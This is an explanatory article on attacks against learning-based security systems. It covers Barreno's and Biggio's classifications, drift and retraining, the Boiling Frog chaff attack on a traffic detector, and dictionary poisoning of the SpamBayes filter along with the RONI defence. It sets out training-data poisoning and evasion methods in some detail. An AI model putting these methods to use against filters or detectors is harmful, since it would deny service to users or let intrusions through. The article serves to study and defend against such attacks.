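# What attackers want from machine-learning systems: denial of service, gradual poisoning, and the classification of attacks

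## What is a security system that learns, and how can it fail?

A security system that learns is a filter, detector or gate that uses data to form its rule for telling harmful inputs from harmless ones. Spam filters, malware scanners, some login systems and many network intrusion detection systems (programs that watch a network's traffic for signs of a break-in) work this way. In the older method, an expert wrote the rules by hand. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) recounts that hand-written rules often missed new kinds of break-in, and that researchers turned to machine learning because a system trained on examples of traffic can flag activity that no hand-written rule describes.

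That reliance on data also makes the system vulnerable. An adversary who supplies part of the data, or who studies how the system responds, may be able to make it fail. Barreno and colleagues classified these attacks, and later researchers built on their scheme. Understanding the scheme requires some vocabulary from machine learning and computer security.

### Training and the decision boundary

The core of such a system is a classifier, a function that assigns each input to a class. Security applications mostly need two classes, legitimate and malicious. The input might be an email, a program file or a stretch of network traffic. The system first turns it into a list of measurements called features, such as which words an email contains or which permissions a phone app requests.

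Training starts from labelled examples, meaning inputs whose true class somebody already knows. The labels might come from people sorting the examples by hand, or from running each one on a test machine and watching what happens, as Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, suggest. A learning algorithm then searches a family of candidate functions, Ω, for the one that does best on the examples:

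$$f^* = \arg\min_{f \in \Omega} \sum_{(x,y) \in X} \ell(y, f(x)) + \lambda \rho(f)$$

Here X is the training set, which pairs each input x with its label y. The loss ℓ penalizes each wrong answer. The term ρ grows with the complexity of the function, and the weight λ sets how much that complexity counts. Without the second term, the search can settle on a lookup table that stores every training email next to its label. Such a table makes no errors on the training set but can't classify any email outside it.

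A trained classifier divides the space of possible inputs into regions, and the border where its answer changes is the decision boundary. With two features, one could draw the boundary as a line on paper. Real systems use hundreds of features or more, so nobody can look at the boundary directly, but in either case a small change in the right direction is enough to move an input from just on the malicious side to the legitimate side.

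### Two kinds of error

Few boundaries put every input on the correct side. In security, the "positive" class is by convention the malicious one, as in a medical test where a positive result is bad news. A false positive is a legitimate input the classifier treats as malicious, and a false negative is a malicious input it treats as legitimate. The invented counts below are for a login gate that handles 10,000 attempts in a month.

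| Who is trying to log in | Gate admits | Gate refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate user | 9,801 (correct) | 99 (false positives) | 9,900 |
| Impostor | 5 (false negatives) | 95 (correct) | 100 |

This gate handles 98.96% of attempts correctly, but a gate that admitted everybody would score 99%, since only one attempt in a hundred comes from an impostor. The gate refuses 1% of legitimate attempts, yet those 99 attempts make up more than half of its 194 refusals. When legitimate inputs far outnumber malicious ones, overall accuracy is a poor measure of performance, and wrongful refusals and wrongful admissions should be counted separately.

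False negatives and false positives also tend to violate different security goals, which are requirements that protect something of value. Barreno and colleagues give a classifier two such goals. The integrity goal is to keep attackers from reaching the system's assets, and false negatives violate it because they let malicious inputs through. The availability goal is to keep attackers from interfering with normal operation, and false positives tend to violate it because the classifier turns legitimate inputs away. Different adversaries may want different errors. A virus writer needs a false negative, while an unscrupulous merchant, in their example, wants false positives so that an intrusion detector mistakes a competitor's customers for intruders and blocks them.

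In *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026) note that even a fairly small false positive rate can lead users to distrust a malware detector and ignore its warnings. They broadly rank the direct harm of false positives, which is inconvenience, below the data loss and downtime that missed malware can cause.

### Why the classifier needs new data

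Minimising errors on old examples is only worthwhile if new inputs resemble them. This assumption, called stationarity, is that new inputs come from the same distribution as the training set. When it holds, a low error rate on a large enough training set is reasonable evidence that the error rate on new inputs will also be low.

The statistical properties of security data rarely stay the same for long. Their change over time is usually called *concept drift*. In malware, according to *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026), drift comes mainly from changes to the malware itself, such as new functions, disguised code and adaptation to other environments.

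Berruz Chungata and colleagues measured how retraining affects a classifier's accuracy. They took 23,190 samples of Android malware from five families, sorted each family by date, and split it into batches of 50. They then tested how well four types of classifier could identify a sample's family. When they trained only on the first batch and tested on all later ones, the best type averaged 84.2% accuracy. When they retrained on every batch, the worst type averaged 93.3% and the best 96.7%.

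The direction of that result is believable, but the gap is probably too wide. The researchers had too few samples for a separate validation set, so they tuned each classifier's settings on the same test data they used to score it, and they call the outcome an upper bound on performance. This also favours retraining, because each retrained classifier was tuned on the batch used to score it, while the fixed classifier had that advantage only on the first batch. The task was also to separate malware from other malware, which differs somewhat from what a phone's malware scanner does.

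The remedy in any case is retraining, which means fitting the model again on data that include inputs collected during operation. *Trident* (2026), a paper on malware detection with language models, describes the usual routine, in which experts periodically label a selection of new samples, add them to the training set and train the classifier again. Expert labelling is slow and expensive. One way to reduce the work is to retrain only when a statistical test finds that the data have shifted. With one such test, Berruz Chungata and colleagues got 94.8% from their best classifier type while training less than half as many models. In online learning, at the other extreme, the model trains continuously on the inputs it receives.

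In security, an attacker may be causing the drift. Barreno and colleagues point out that an attacker with some control over either the training data or the later inputs can easily break stationarity, and they call learning under a broken stationarity assumption the crux of the whole problem. Retraining helps when the attacker has changed only the later inputs. It is riskier when the attacker can also get material into the data collected for the next round. Online learning is even more exposed to this risk because, as Barreno and colleagues noted in 2006, a model that changes all the time gives an adversary the opportunity to shape the change.

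### Fingerprinting models

A fingerprinting model is a classifier that recognises a device or a person by measured traits. Its most common security use is authentication, which means checking a claimed identity. *Explainable Black-Box Attacks Against Model-based Authentication* (Garcia, Choi and colleagues, 2018) describes the procedure. A user u first registers, and the system updates its classifier F to cover the new user. Later, someone who claims to be u presents a vector x of k measured features. The system computes F(u, x), then admits the person if the result is 1 and refuses if it is 0.

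The features can be almost anything that differs between users and stays fairly steady for each one. One system that Garcia and colleagues studied recognises computers by small differences in timing when they exchange messages over a USB connection. Face recognition uses measurements of a face instead. In both cases the model may compute other information internally, such as which registered user the vector most resembles and with what confidence, but the person at the gate is told only yes or no.

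The authentication literature often reverses the meaning of "positive". For Garcia and colleagues, a false positive is an impostor whom the system admits, because the positive answer is "yes, this is the user". In the convention of the table above, that impostor is a false negative. *CSI-RFF* (2026), a paper on recognising Wi-Fi devices, stays closer to the security usage, defining its "false alarm rate" as the probability of rejecting a legitimate device.

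Wi-Fi fingerprinting is one of several methods that identify radio transmitters by flaws in their hardware. No two oscillators or amplifiers are exactly alike, and the differences leave traces in the signal. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) stress in *On a General Theoretical Framework for Radio Frequency Fingerprint-Based Authentication* that the receiver never measures those flaws directly. The signal also passes through the air and the receiver's own imperfect electronics, so the same device gives a slightly different reading each time. The system must therefore accept a region of readings around each device's typical one. It will sometimes reject legitimate devices if that region is too narrow, and accept other devices and impostors if it is too wide.

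Ships broadcast their identity and position over a radio system called AIS, which cannot check that the identity is true. In *Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS*, Abdul Razak, Turgut and colleagues (2026) recorded this traffic at the Istanbul Strait over 13 days, enrolled 35 vessels, and tested whether a detector could pick out transmitters that were not enrolled. The detector adds up evidence over up to 50 consecutive transmissions and raises an alarm when the total crosses a threshold. At least ten days after enrolment, with the threshold set to allow false alarms on 5% of genuine traffic, it caught 85.3% of the unknown transmitters. It caught 74.0% when false alarms were limited to 2%, and 63.7% at 1%. These figures are best cases because the researchers chose the thresholds using the test data.

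In practice an operator has to fix the threshold beforehand, which again assumes stationarity. A threshold that gave 5% false alarms during the enrolment session gave 20.9% when the researchers reused it ten or more days later, because the readings of genuine ships had shifted, without any attack. The researchers left the trained network alone and reset only the threshold, using the first 4.7 hours of genuine traffic from the new recording. False alarms on the rest fell to 5.3%, with 88.8% of unknown transmitters caught. Resetting the threshold is retraining on a very small scale, and it shares retraining's weakness of assuming that the new traffic is genuine. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker who transmitted during those hours would pass for an enrolled ship and push the threshold up, and a higher threshold means fewer alarms for impostors later.

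Consumer devices also update themselves. Apple's *Facial matching security*, a support page on the Face ID system that unlocks iPhones, describes two ways this happens. After a successful match, the phone may keep the new measurement of the face and use it for a limited number of further matches. After a near miss, if the user immediately enters the passcode, the phone captures the face again and adds the result to the stored data. No expert labels the new data in either case. The passcode serves as the label after a near miss, but after a successful match the only evidence that the new face is the owner's is the model's own output.

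### Attacks, intrusions and threat models

Barreno and colleagues use *attack* only for actions that target the learning system. They call an action that targets the computer or network it protects an *intrusion*. For example, someone might send a company odd but harmless traffic for months, until its detector accepts such traffic as normal, and then send a malicious program that looks much the same. The harmless traffic is the attack, and the malicious program is the intrusion.

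In that story the attack serves the intrusion, but an attack can also succeed without one. The merchant who wants a competitor's customers blocked has no interest in breaking into the competitor's shop, and a defender who counts only break-ins would miss the attack. Sometimes a single input does both jobs, as when a doctored photograph fools a face recognition system and logs an impostor in. Even then, "attack" describes how the classifier came to be wrong, and "intrusion" describes what happened to the system behind it.

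Whether a system is secure depends on which attackers it has to withstand. A threat model describes what those attackers want and what they can do. For a learning system, this includes how much of the training data they can supply and whether they can also choose the labels. A spammer targeting a filter that recipients train by hand controls the text of the messages but probably not the "spam" label they attach. Barreno and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the learning algorithm. When unsure, they prefer to overestimate the attacker, which is common practice in security research.

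A threat model also determines which attacks a result covers. Abdul Razak and colleagues assume an adversary who can write any identity into a ship's messages but cannot alter the flaws of the transmitter that sends them. Their detection rates therefore apply to ships that use ordinary equipment to lie about their identity. The rates do not cover an adversary who has a good enough recording of another ship's signal, and a good enough transmitter, to replay the waveform with its flaws included.

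## How do Barreno and Biggio classify attacks?

Barreno and colleagues classify attacks along three axes: which errors the attacker wants from the classifier, whether the attacker can reach the training data, and how many inputs the attacker cares about. The virus writer and the unscrupulous merchant, for example, want different errors. Barreno and colleagues published a first version of the classification in 2006 and a fuller one in 2010.

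### Three axes and eight kinds of attack

The *influence* axis separates attacks by what the attacker can reach. In a causative attack, also called train-time poisoning, the attacker controls some of the training data and so changes the classifier. In an exploratory attack, or test-time attack, the attacker cannot change the classifier, only send it inputs and perhaps observe its answers.

The *security violation* axis classifies attacks by the security goal they violate, either integrity or availability. Barreno and colleagues define an availability attack as one that causes denial of service, usually through false positives.

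*Specificity* runs from targeted attacks, which concern one input, to indiscriminate attacks, which concern a broad class of inputs. Barreno and colleagues treat every axis as a spectrum, especially this one. A spammer who would be satisfied with delivering any one of five messages falls between the two ends.

Each of the three axes has two categories, which gives eight kinds of attack. Barreno and colleagues illustrate all of them with a spam filter that judges an email by the words in it.

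| Influence | Specificity | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causative | Targeted | Train the filter to pass one particular spam | Train the filter to block one particular legitimate message |
| Causative | Indiscriminate | Train the filter to pass any one of several spams | Train the filter to block normal email broadly |
| Exploratory | Targeted | Disguise one chosen spam | Flood one chosen inbox with unwanted replies |
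| Exploratory | Indiscriminate | Disguise any spam that will get through | Flood any of several inboxes |

In a causative integrity attack, the spammer sends harmless emails before the campaign that reuse the words of the planned spam, so that the filter learns to associate those words with legitimate mail. For example, the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" can become "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" The second version reads like consumer advice, but a filter that registers only which words occur can't tell the two apart. The attack fails if the filter doesn't retrain on the harmless emails in time. It is also harder when the pitch needs a word like "Viagra", which is already a strong sign of spam.

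The causative availability attack instead makes the filter block normal mail. The attacker sends messages that combine recognisable spam with ordinary words. When the filter trains on them as spam, it learns to treat those words as signs of spam and starts to block normal messages that contain them. This attack also requires the attacker's messages to end up in the training set, which Barreno and colleagues consider realistic because many filters train on all available mail.

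Exploratory integrity attacks try to evade detection, for example by replacing common spam words with rarer synonyms. They are limited in practice because the spammer needs a way to find out whether a disguise worked, a heavily disguised pitch may sell less, and sending many trial messages may itself look suspicious.

In the exploratory availability example, the attacker sends spam to strangers with the victim's address in the "From" line. Bounced messages, holiday auto-replies and angry complaints then bury the victim's real mail. This example fits the scheme least well because the replies are not spam. A filter that lets them in has made no mistake, so the victim loses the use of the inbox without any false positives. The word "usually" in the definition leaves room for this. Specificity also means something different here, since the flood affects everything in the inbox and the attacker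 can choose which person to target but not which message.

### Two meanings of "availability"

In 2006, Barreno and colleagues defined an availability attack differently, as one that causes so many errors, both false negatives and false positives, that the system becomes effectively unusable. Their running example was a network intrusion detector. A targeted causative availability attack made the detector unusable for one person or service, and an indiscriminate one made it unusable altogether. Their only example of an exploratory availability attack was finding a set of inputs that the detector misclassifies.

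The two definitions classify some attacks differently. If an attacker makes a filter block one customer's emailed order and changes nothing else, this is a targeted availability attack under the 2010 definition. It hardly qualifies under the 2006 definition, because a filter that loses one email is still usable. If an attacker poisons a detector so that it misses nine intrusions in ten but never disturbs legitimate traffic, this is only an integrity attack under the 2010 definition. But the detector's owner would probably call it unusable, which comes close to the 2006 meaning of an availability attack.

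At first, only the emphasis shifted. In 2006, Barreno and colleagues had already described a causative availability attack that makes a detector reject many legitimate web connections, and they added that such an attack might force an administrator to disable the detector. Both meanings remained in use. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011), which shares three authors with the 2010 paper, gives the 2006 definition in its list of axes and the 2010 definition a few lines later.

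### The exploratory and causative games

In the 2010 paper, Barreno and colleagues also describe an attack as a game between a defender and an attacker. The defender's move is to choose a learning procedure, and the attacker's move is to choose a procedure for producing data. Both players commit to a method before either sees a particular email or a finished classifier. The exploratory game then goes as follows:

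1. The defender chooses a learning procedure H.
2. The attacker chooses a procedure $A_E$ for producing the inputs that will test the classifier.
3. A training set X arrives from a distribution $P_T$, over which the attacker has no control.
4. The learning procedure turns the training set into a classifier, f = H(X).
5. The attacker's procedure produces a distribution of test inputs, $P_E = A_E(X, f)$.
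6. The classifier labels a set E of inputs from $P_E$, and the players add up the cost:

$$\sum_{(x,y) \in E} C(x, f(x), y)$$

C is the cost to the defender when an input x, whose true class is y, receives the answer f(x). For simplicity, Barreno and colleagues assume that every cost to the defender benefits the attacker by a similar amount.

The attacker commits to $A_E$ before the classifier exists, but $A_E$ is a procedure that takes X and f as inputs, so the malicious inputs can still fit the finished classifier. The procedure's access to X and f depends on the setting. In the worst case for the defender, it has complete access to both. In milder cases it may be given only part of the training set or the general type of classifier, or it may have to query the classifier and learn from the answers, which Barreno and colleagues call *probing*. They contrast their game with an earlier one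 by Dalvi and colleagues (2004), in which the attacker adapts to the original classifier and cannot take account of the improved one that the defender actually uses.

The causative game changes two of these steps. In step 2 the attacker also chooses a procedure $A_T$ for the training data, and in step 3 $A_T$ produces the distribution $P_T$. Training, testing and summing the costs work as before. In the watch example, $A_T$ supplies the harmless emails about watches and $A_E$ supplies the advertisement.

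The total cost depends on how the classifier f performs on the test set E. In the exploratory game, the defender controls f and the attacker controls E, whereas in the causative game the attacker influences both. The attacker may completely control a fraction of the training examples or only slightly bias how the data are generated.

According to Barreno and colleagues, the influence axis determines the structure of the game and the order of moves. The defender always moves first, but the attacker's choices enter at different stages depending on the type of influence. The other two axes determine the general shape of the cost function C. An integrity attack puts the high costs on false negatives, and an availability attack puts them on false positives. A targeted attack concentrates the cost on a few inputs, while an indiscriminate attack spreads it over many.

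The same filtering results can give very different scores depending on what the attacker wants. In a hypothetical example, a filter receives 900 legitimate emails and 100 spam emails, blocks 90 of the legitimate ones and lets 20 of the spam emails through. If each error the attacker wants scores 1 and everything else scores 0, the total is 20 for an indiscriminate integrity attack and 90 for an indiscriminate availability attack. For an attacker who wants one customer's order blocked, the total is 1 if that order is among the 90 blocked emails and 0 otherwise.

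### The iterated game

These games end after one round of training and testing. Barreno and colleagues briefly add that the players can also repeat the game. In the iterated game, each player knows everything that happened in earlier rounds and tries to do as well as possible across all rounds. A round that gains the attacker nothing can therefore still be worth playing if it leaves the classifier in a worse state for later rounds. The defender can also use what earlier rounds have revealed about the attacker.

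Later in the paper, Barreno and colleagues work out one version of a repeated game as a defence. The defender has M "experts", which may be classifiers with different security properties, and combines their advice into one prediction. The game lasts K rounds. In round k:

1. The defender updates the rule $h^{(k)}$ for combining the experts' advice, according to a strategy chosen at the start.
2. The attacker chooses a distribution $P^{(k)}$, and may change tactics completely from one round to the next.
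3. An input $x^{(k)}$ with true class $y^{(k)}$ arrives from that distribution.
4. Each expert m gives a prediction $g_m^{(k)}$, and the rule combines these into the defender's prediction $\hat{y}^{(k)}$.
5. The defender pays the cost of that prediction.

An attacker may control all the data in this game, so the defender cannot hope for a low total cost in every case. The aim is instead to keep down the *regret*, which is the difference between the defender's total cost and that of the expert who turns out to have done best:

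$$R_K = \sum_{k=1}^{K} C(x^{(k)}, \hat{y}^{(k)}, y^{(k)}) - \min_{m} \sum_{k=1}^{K} C(x^{(k)}, g_m^{(k)}, y^{(k)})$$

For some variants of the game, some combining rules have regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds K, so the average regret per round approaches zero. Over a long game the defender does almost as well as the best expert, without knowing in advance which one that will be. The attacker therefore needs an attack that works against a whole set of classifiers. The guarantee is only relative to the best expert, so an attacker who fools every expert also fools the combination. Barreno and colleagues suggest that the defender can respond to a successful attack by adding a new expert designed to counter it.

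### Privacy as a third violation

An attacker may also benefit from a classifier that makes no errors. Barreno and colleagues wrote in 2006 that someone who knows the decision boundary may be able to infer confidential information about the training set. In 2010 they suggested this problem as a direction for future research. Their example was again a spam filter, whose treatment of certain keywords might reveal what its owner's email is usually about or who sends it. They did not make this a category of attack in either paper.

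In 2011, Huang and colleagues added privacy as a third kind of security violation, which they noted the 2006 version had not covered. This expanded the grid from eight cells to twelve. In a privacy violation, the attacker obtains information from the learning system that compromises the secrecy or privacy of its users. This can involve either kind of influence. An attacker might probe a finished model to learn about its training data, or supply some of the training examples in a way that makes the model reveal something about the others.

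Huang and colleagues call privacy violations qualitatively different from integrity and availability violations and discuss them in a separate section. One reason may be that the game's cost function scores each answer against the input's true class, so it doesn't capture the harm when a filter labels every email correctly but leaks its owner's correspondence.

### Biggio's model of the attacker

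*Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2017; first published in a journal in 2014) starts from the version with three violations. It is written for designers who must choose a classifier before anyone has attacked it. Ordinary testing does not help them choose, because it assumes that the distribution of the data will not change. The paper proposes a what-if analysis, in which the designer describes a hypothetical attacker, generates the data that attacker would produce, and measures how the classifier performs on them.

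The description has four parts, and Barreno's three axes survive inside two of them.

| Part | What the designer specifies | Relation to Barreno's axes |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The violation (integrity, availability or privacy) and the specificity | Contains two axes, security violation and specificity |
| Knowledge | What the attacker knows of the training data, features, algorithm, parameters and answers | Not an axis |
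| Capability | The influence (causative or exploratory), any control over the proportions of the classes, which samples and how many the attacker controls, and which features the attacker can change and how far | Contains the influence axis |
| Strategy | How the attacker changes the class proportions, what fraction of each class the attacker manipulates, and how the features change | Not an axis |

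Biggio and colleagues express the attacker's goal as a quantity to optimise. In an indiscriminate integrity violation, this might be the fraction of malicious samples that get through. In a targeted privacy violation, the attacker might try to obtain one user's fingerprint data with as few queries as possible. For availability violations, they keep the 2010 meaning of denying access to legitimate users.

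Barreno and colleagues had already stated what they assumed the attacker knew, and their procedure $A_E$ could have access to more or less of the classifier. Biggio and colleagues divided the attacker's knowledge into components that a designer can check one by one.

The strategy follows from the other three parts, because the model assumes a rational attacker who picks the best strategy available. In their example, a spam filter adds up the weights of the listed words that occur in an email, plus a constant, and treats the email as legitimate if the total is below zero. The attacker knows all the weights and can change at most $n_{max}$ words in each spam, by adding or disguising them. The best strategy is to go through the words in order of absolute weight, largest first, and make every change that lowers the total until $n_{max}$ words have been changed.

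An invented spam message contains "pills" (weight 2.0) and "free" (0.8). With a constant of −1.3, its total is 1.5, so the filter blocks it. If an attacker can make only one change, adding "meeting" (−1.2) lowers the total to 0.3, and the message is still blocked. Misspelling "pills" instead lowers the total to −0.5, and the message gets through.

To turn a strategy into test data, Biggio and colleagues describe each sample by its class Y, its features X and a yes-or-no variable A that records whether the attacker has manipulated it:

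$$p(X, Y, A) = p(Y)\, p(A \mid Y)\, p(X \mid Y, A)$$

Each factor corresponds to one element of the strategy. p(Y) gives the class proportions, p(A | Y) gives the fraction of each class that the attacker manipulates, and p(X | Y, A) gives the manipulated features. The designer draws a class, decides at random whether the sample is manipulated, then draws its features, and repeats this until the data set is large enough. Training and test data each have their own version of the formula, and an exploratory attack changes only the test version. Samples that the attacker has not manipulated keep their original distribution.

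Biggio and colleagues applied the model to three systems. The first was the spam filter, for which they compared eight classifiers that performed about equally well without an attack but very differently under one. Changing 30 to 50 words per email, depending on the classifier, was enough to get every spam through. One classifier degraded clearly more slowly than the rest, but a designer who had looked only at ordinary accuracy would have had no reason to prefer it.

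Their second system was a gate that checks both a face and a fingerprint. They tested it against a targeted, exploratory integrity attack, in which an impostor fakes one of the two traits. At a setting where the gate accepts 90% of genuine users and 0.1% of ordinary impostors, an impostor with a perfect copy of the user's face got in 10% of the time, and one with a perfect copy of the fingerprint got in about 70% of the time. These numbers are pessimistic, as Biggio and colleagues acknowledge, because they made no physical fakes and instead gave the impostor the genuine user's matching score.

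The third was an intrusion detector that learns what normal network packets look like from the frequencies of the bytes in them. In this causative attack, the attacker plants packets in the training data that have the same byte frequencies as the planned intrusions, but with the bytes shuffled so that the packets do nothing. Biggio and colleagues compared two settings of the detector. The setting that performed slightly better without an attack became the worse of the two once planted packets made up about 1% of the training data. The other setting's performance barely changed until planted packets exceeded 30%.

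All three examples are integrity attacks. The model can also describe attacks on availability and privacy, but the paper tests neither, so its results are evidence about how to compare classifiers under evasion and provide little evidence about how to compare them under denial of service.

### Where the "time horizon" comes from

In a 2018 summary, Garcia and colleagues give a different list, writing that Barreno and Biggio classified attacks by the attacker's knowledge, intended influence, time horizon and type of security violation. Influence and violation are two of Barreno's axes, and knowledge is part of Biggio's model. But the list leaves out specificity, which both schemes include, and neither scheme has a time horizon dimension.

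The missing specificity matters even for Garcia and colleagues' own attack, in which the attacker impersonates registered users of an authentication system at test time without any information about the victims. They concede that this attacker cannot choose which user to impersonate, which limits the attack's specificity.

Garcia and colleagues illustrate the time horizon with an attacker who makes gradual changes over a long period, poisoning each retraining in turn. In their other example, an attacker denies service by making a classifier misclassify all future inputs. This is closer to the 2006 meaning of availability than to the 2010 one.

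The original papers discuss time, but not as part of the classification. In a 2006 passage on online learning, Barreno and colleagues warned that gradual causative attacks may be difficult to detect. Towards the end of that paper, they analyse an attacker who shifts an anomaly detector towards a chosen point over T retrainings. The attacker has to balance the number of retrainings against the number of planted data points, so time is a variable in the calculation. But they would label the attack "causative targeted integrity" whether it took two retrainings or two hundred. In the 2010 paper, time is instead measured by the number of rounds in an iterated game.

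Biggio and colleagues mention time twice, both times in connection with the data, and don't discuss how long an attacker is prepared to wait. If legitimate inputs drift, the designer can let their distribution depend on a time t and model the attack at time t as a function of it. If each planted sample depends on the current training set, the designer has to generate the samples one after another.

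The closest match for the phrase is in the paper by Huang and colleagues, who write that poisoning strategies lasting several weeks differ in the "time horizon" over which the attacker carries them out. Garcia and colleagues cite that paper in their next paragraph, so they may have taken the term from it, but they do not say so. The addition is useful because a sudden attack and a gradual one can fall in the same place on all three of Barreno's axes, yet a defender may be much more likely to notice one than the other.

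### One attack on every dimension

Huang and colleagues describe an attack on an internet provider's detector, which learns the normal pattern of traffic volumes on the network's links and raises an alarm when the volumes depart from it. The detector retrains every week on the previous week's traffic, after discarding whatever it flagged as abnormal. An attacker who plans to flood one route first spends some weeks sending extra traffic, known as *chaff*, along that route, and increases the amount each week. Because each increase is small, much of the chaff escapes the alarm and enters the next training set. The detector gradually learns to treat large swings on that route as normal. The attacker then stops the chaff and sends the flood. Huang and colleagues call this the Boiling Frog method, after the folk tale about a frog in slowly heated water.

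| Dimension | Classification |
|---|---|
| Influence | Causative, since the chaff enters the data for each retraining |
| Security violation | Integrity, since the detector treats the flood as normal traffic |
| Specificity | Targeted at one route |
| Knowledge | The detection method, its published features, and the current traffic volume at the point where the chaff enters |
| Capability | Can add traffic up to the capacity of the links, but cannot delay or remove other people's traffic or falsify the volume reports |
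| Strategy | Increase the chaff by a constant factor each week, then stop and send the flood |
| Time horizon | Several weekly retrainings |

The entry for knowledge describes one of three versions that Huang and colleagues studied. In the weakest version, the attacker knows nothing about the traffic and adds chaff at random. In the strongest, the attacker knows the traffic on every link, including future traffic, which no real attacker could know.

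The security violation is the entry most likely to confuse readers, because network engineers call this kind of flood a denial-of-service attack. In Barreno's vocabulary, the flood is the intrusion and the chaff is the attack on the learning system. That attack succeeds when the detector misses the flood, which is a false negative, so it violates integrity. It would have been an availability attack if the chaff had made the detector raise alarms about other customers' ordinary traffic and the provider had blocked those customers as a result.

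## How does poisoned training data deny service?

Poisoned training data can deny service by teaching a classifier to reject inputs it should accept, whereas the chaff in the Boiling Frog attack taught a detector to accept traffic it should have flagged. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) describes such an attack on SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter with more than 700,000 downloads. The researchers made the filter useless by controlling 1% of its training emails.

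### How ordinary words become evidence of spam

SpamBayes splits each email into tokens, which are mostly words, and gives every token a score between 0 and 1. The raw score of a token w is

$$P_S(w) = \frac{s_w}{s_w + h_w}$$

Here $s_w$ is the share of spam emails in the training set that contain w, and $h_w$ is the share of legitimate emails that do. A word that occurs only in spam scores 1, a word equally common in both classes scores 0.5, and a word that occurs only in legitimate mail scores 0. SpamBayes moves the scores of rare words towards a default value, since a few emails are weak evidence. To classify a new email, it combines up to 150 of the most informative word scores into a message score. By default, it labels the email legitimate if that score is at most 0.15, spam if it is above 0.9, and "unsure" in between.

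The attacker sends emails full of ordinary words and relies on the filter to train on them as spam. This works without any labelling mistakes, because a recipient who sorts the training emails by hand will correctly mark the attack emails as spam. Nelson and colleagues let the attacker write any text in the body of an email but gave it little control over the headers.

In an invented inbox of 5,000 legitimate and 5,000 spam emails, "meeting" occurs in 400 legitimate emails and 50 spam emails, so its raw score is 0.11. "Quarterly" occurs in 10 legitimate emails and no spam, so its raw score is 0. After the filter trains on 101 attack emails that contain both words, the score for "meeting" rises to 0.27 and the score for "quarterly" rises to 0.91. Huang and colleagues point out that the scores of rare words change fastest, but rare words are also less likely to appear in the emails the attacker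 wants blocked.

If an attacker can send emails of any length, the best attack email contains every possible token, including every misspelling. Adding a word to the attack emails raises that word's score without changing the scores of other words, and a higher word score never lowers a message's score. An email containing every token is impossible in practice, so Nelson and colleagues simulated its effect. They also tried two realistic substitutes, the 98,568-word Aspell spelling dictionary and a list of the 90,000 most frequent words in Usenet discussion groups. They called all three dictionary attacks, to distinguish them from a focused attack, which uses only words likely to occur in one particular email.

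### What 1% contamination does

Barreno and colleagues report the damage to inboxes of about 1,000 emails, half of them spam, drawn from a public collection of 92,189. At 1% contamination, the attacker contributed about ten emails to each inbox.

| Attack | Legitimate mail classified as legitimate | As unsure | As spam | Spam classified as spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 80% |
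| Aspell dictionary | 66% | 23% | 12% | 98% |
| Usenet list | 47% | 29% | 24% | 99% |
| Optimal (simulated) | 4.6% | 12% | 83% | 100% |

The Usenet list did more damage than the longer Aspell dictionary because it includes the slang and misspellings that people use in real emails. Under every attack, the filter caught more spam than it had before the attack, so a defender who counted only missed spam would conclude that the filter had improved.

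The "unsure" column matters almost as much as the "spam" column. If the email program puts unsure messages in a separate folder, the user has to search that folder for real mail. If it leaves them in the inbox, the user has to read the spam among them. Either way the filter saves little time, and the user may well switch it off.

In the original experiment, with 10,000 training messages, 101 attack emails based on the Usenet list made SpamBayes misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. The attack emails were only about 1% of the messages but a much larger share of the text, because each contained a whole word list. At 2% contamination, they held between six and seven times as many tokens as all the other emails together. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that a defender could look for such large emails. They say an attacker could adjust the emails to avoid a size check, but they did not test how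 well smaller emails would work against one.

### Reject On Negative Impact

Barreno and colleagues' main defence, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), measures what each new email would do to the filter before admitting it to the training set. In their experiments it worked as follows:

1. Take an initial training set of about 1,000 emails and set aside 50 of them, half spam and half legitimate, for calibration.
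2. From the other 950, draw three pairs of sets. Each pair has 100 emails for training and 100 "quiz" emails whose true classes are known.
3. For each pair, train one filter on the 100 training emails and another on the same emails plus the candidate.
4. Run both filters on the quiz emails and record how the candidate changes the number of legitimate emails and the number of spam emails classified correctly. Average each change over the three pairs.
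5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with each calibration email as the candidate, to learn how much an ordinary email changes the results.
6. Reject the candidate if either of its average changes is more than three standard deviations below the median for the calibration emails.

The test is sensitive because its training sets are small. One email added to 100 is about 1% of the total, the level of contamination that ruined the full filter. RONI rejected every dictionary email of all three kinds, each more than five standard deviations from the median. With those emails removed, the filter again recognised 95% of legitimate mail and 87% of spam.

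Without any attack, RONI wrongly rejected 2.8% of legitimate emails and 3.1% of spam. The share of legitimate mail that the filter classified correctly fell from 97% to 95%, but the share of spam rose from 80% to 87%, apparently because training on some ordinary emails does the filter more harm than good. An earlier, smaller test by Nelson and colleagues found no false rejections, but its only harmless candidates were 120 ordinary spam emails.

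RONI also made training about a hundred times slower, since the defender has to train and compare several filters for every candidate. Barreno and colleagues had not optimised their program, and a defender could run much of the work in parallel. They also worry that RONI may reject the first examples of a new type of spam, because these can look more like legitimate mail than like old spam. Rejecting them would undermine the main reason for retraining, which is to teach the filter about new spam.

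The test can detect only the harm that a single email does on its own to emails like those in the quiz set. It is much less effective against the focused attack, whose target may be unlike any email in the quiz set. It also requires the initial emails to be clean, because they supply both the quiz set and the standard for an ordinary email.

Nelson and colleagues also tried a defence that takes less computation. A dictionary attack raises the scores of spam and legitimate mail together, so spam might still score higher than legitimate mail after the attack. They trained the filter on half of the emails and used the other half to choose new thresholds. The filter then never classified legitimate mail as spam, but even at 1% contamination it marked almost all spam as unsure, so the user would still have had to sort the mail by hand.

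### Detectors that write their own blocking rules

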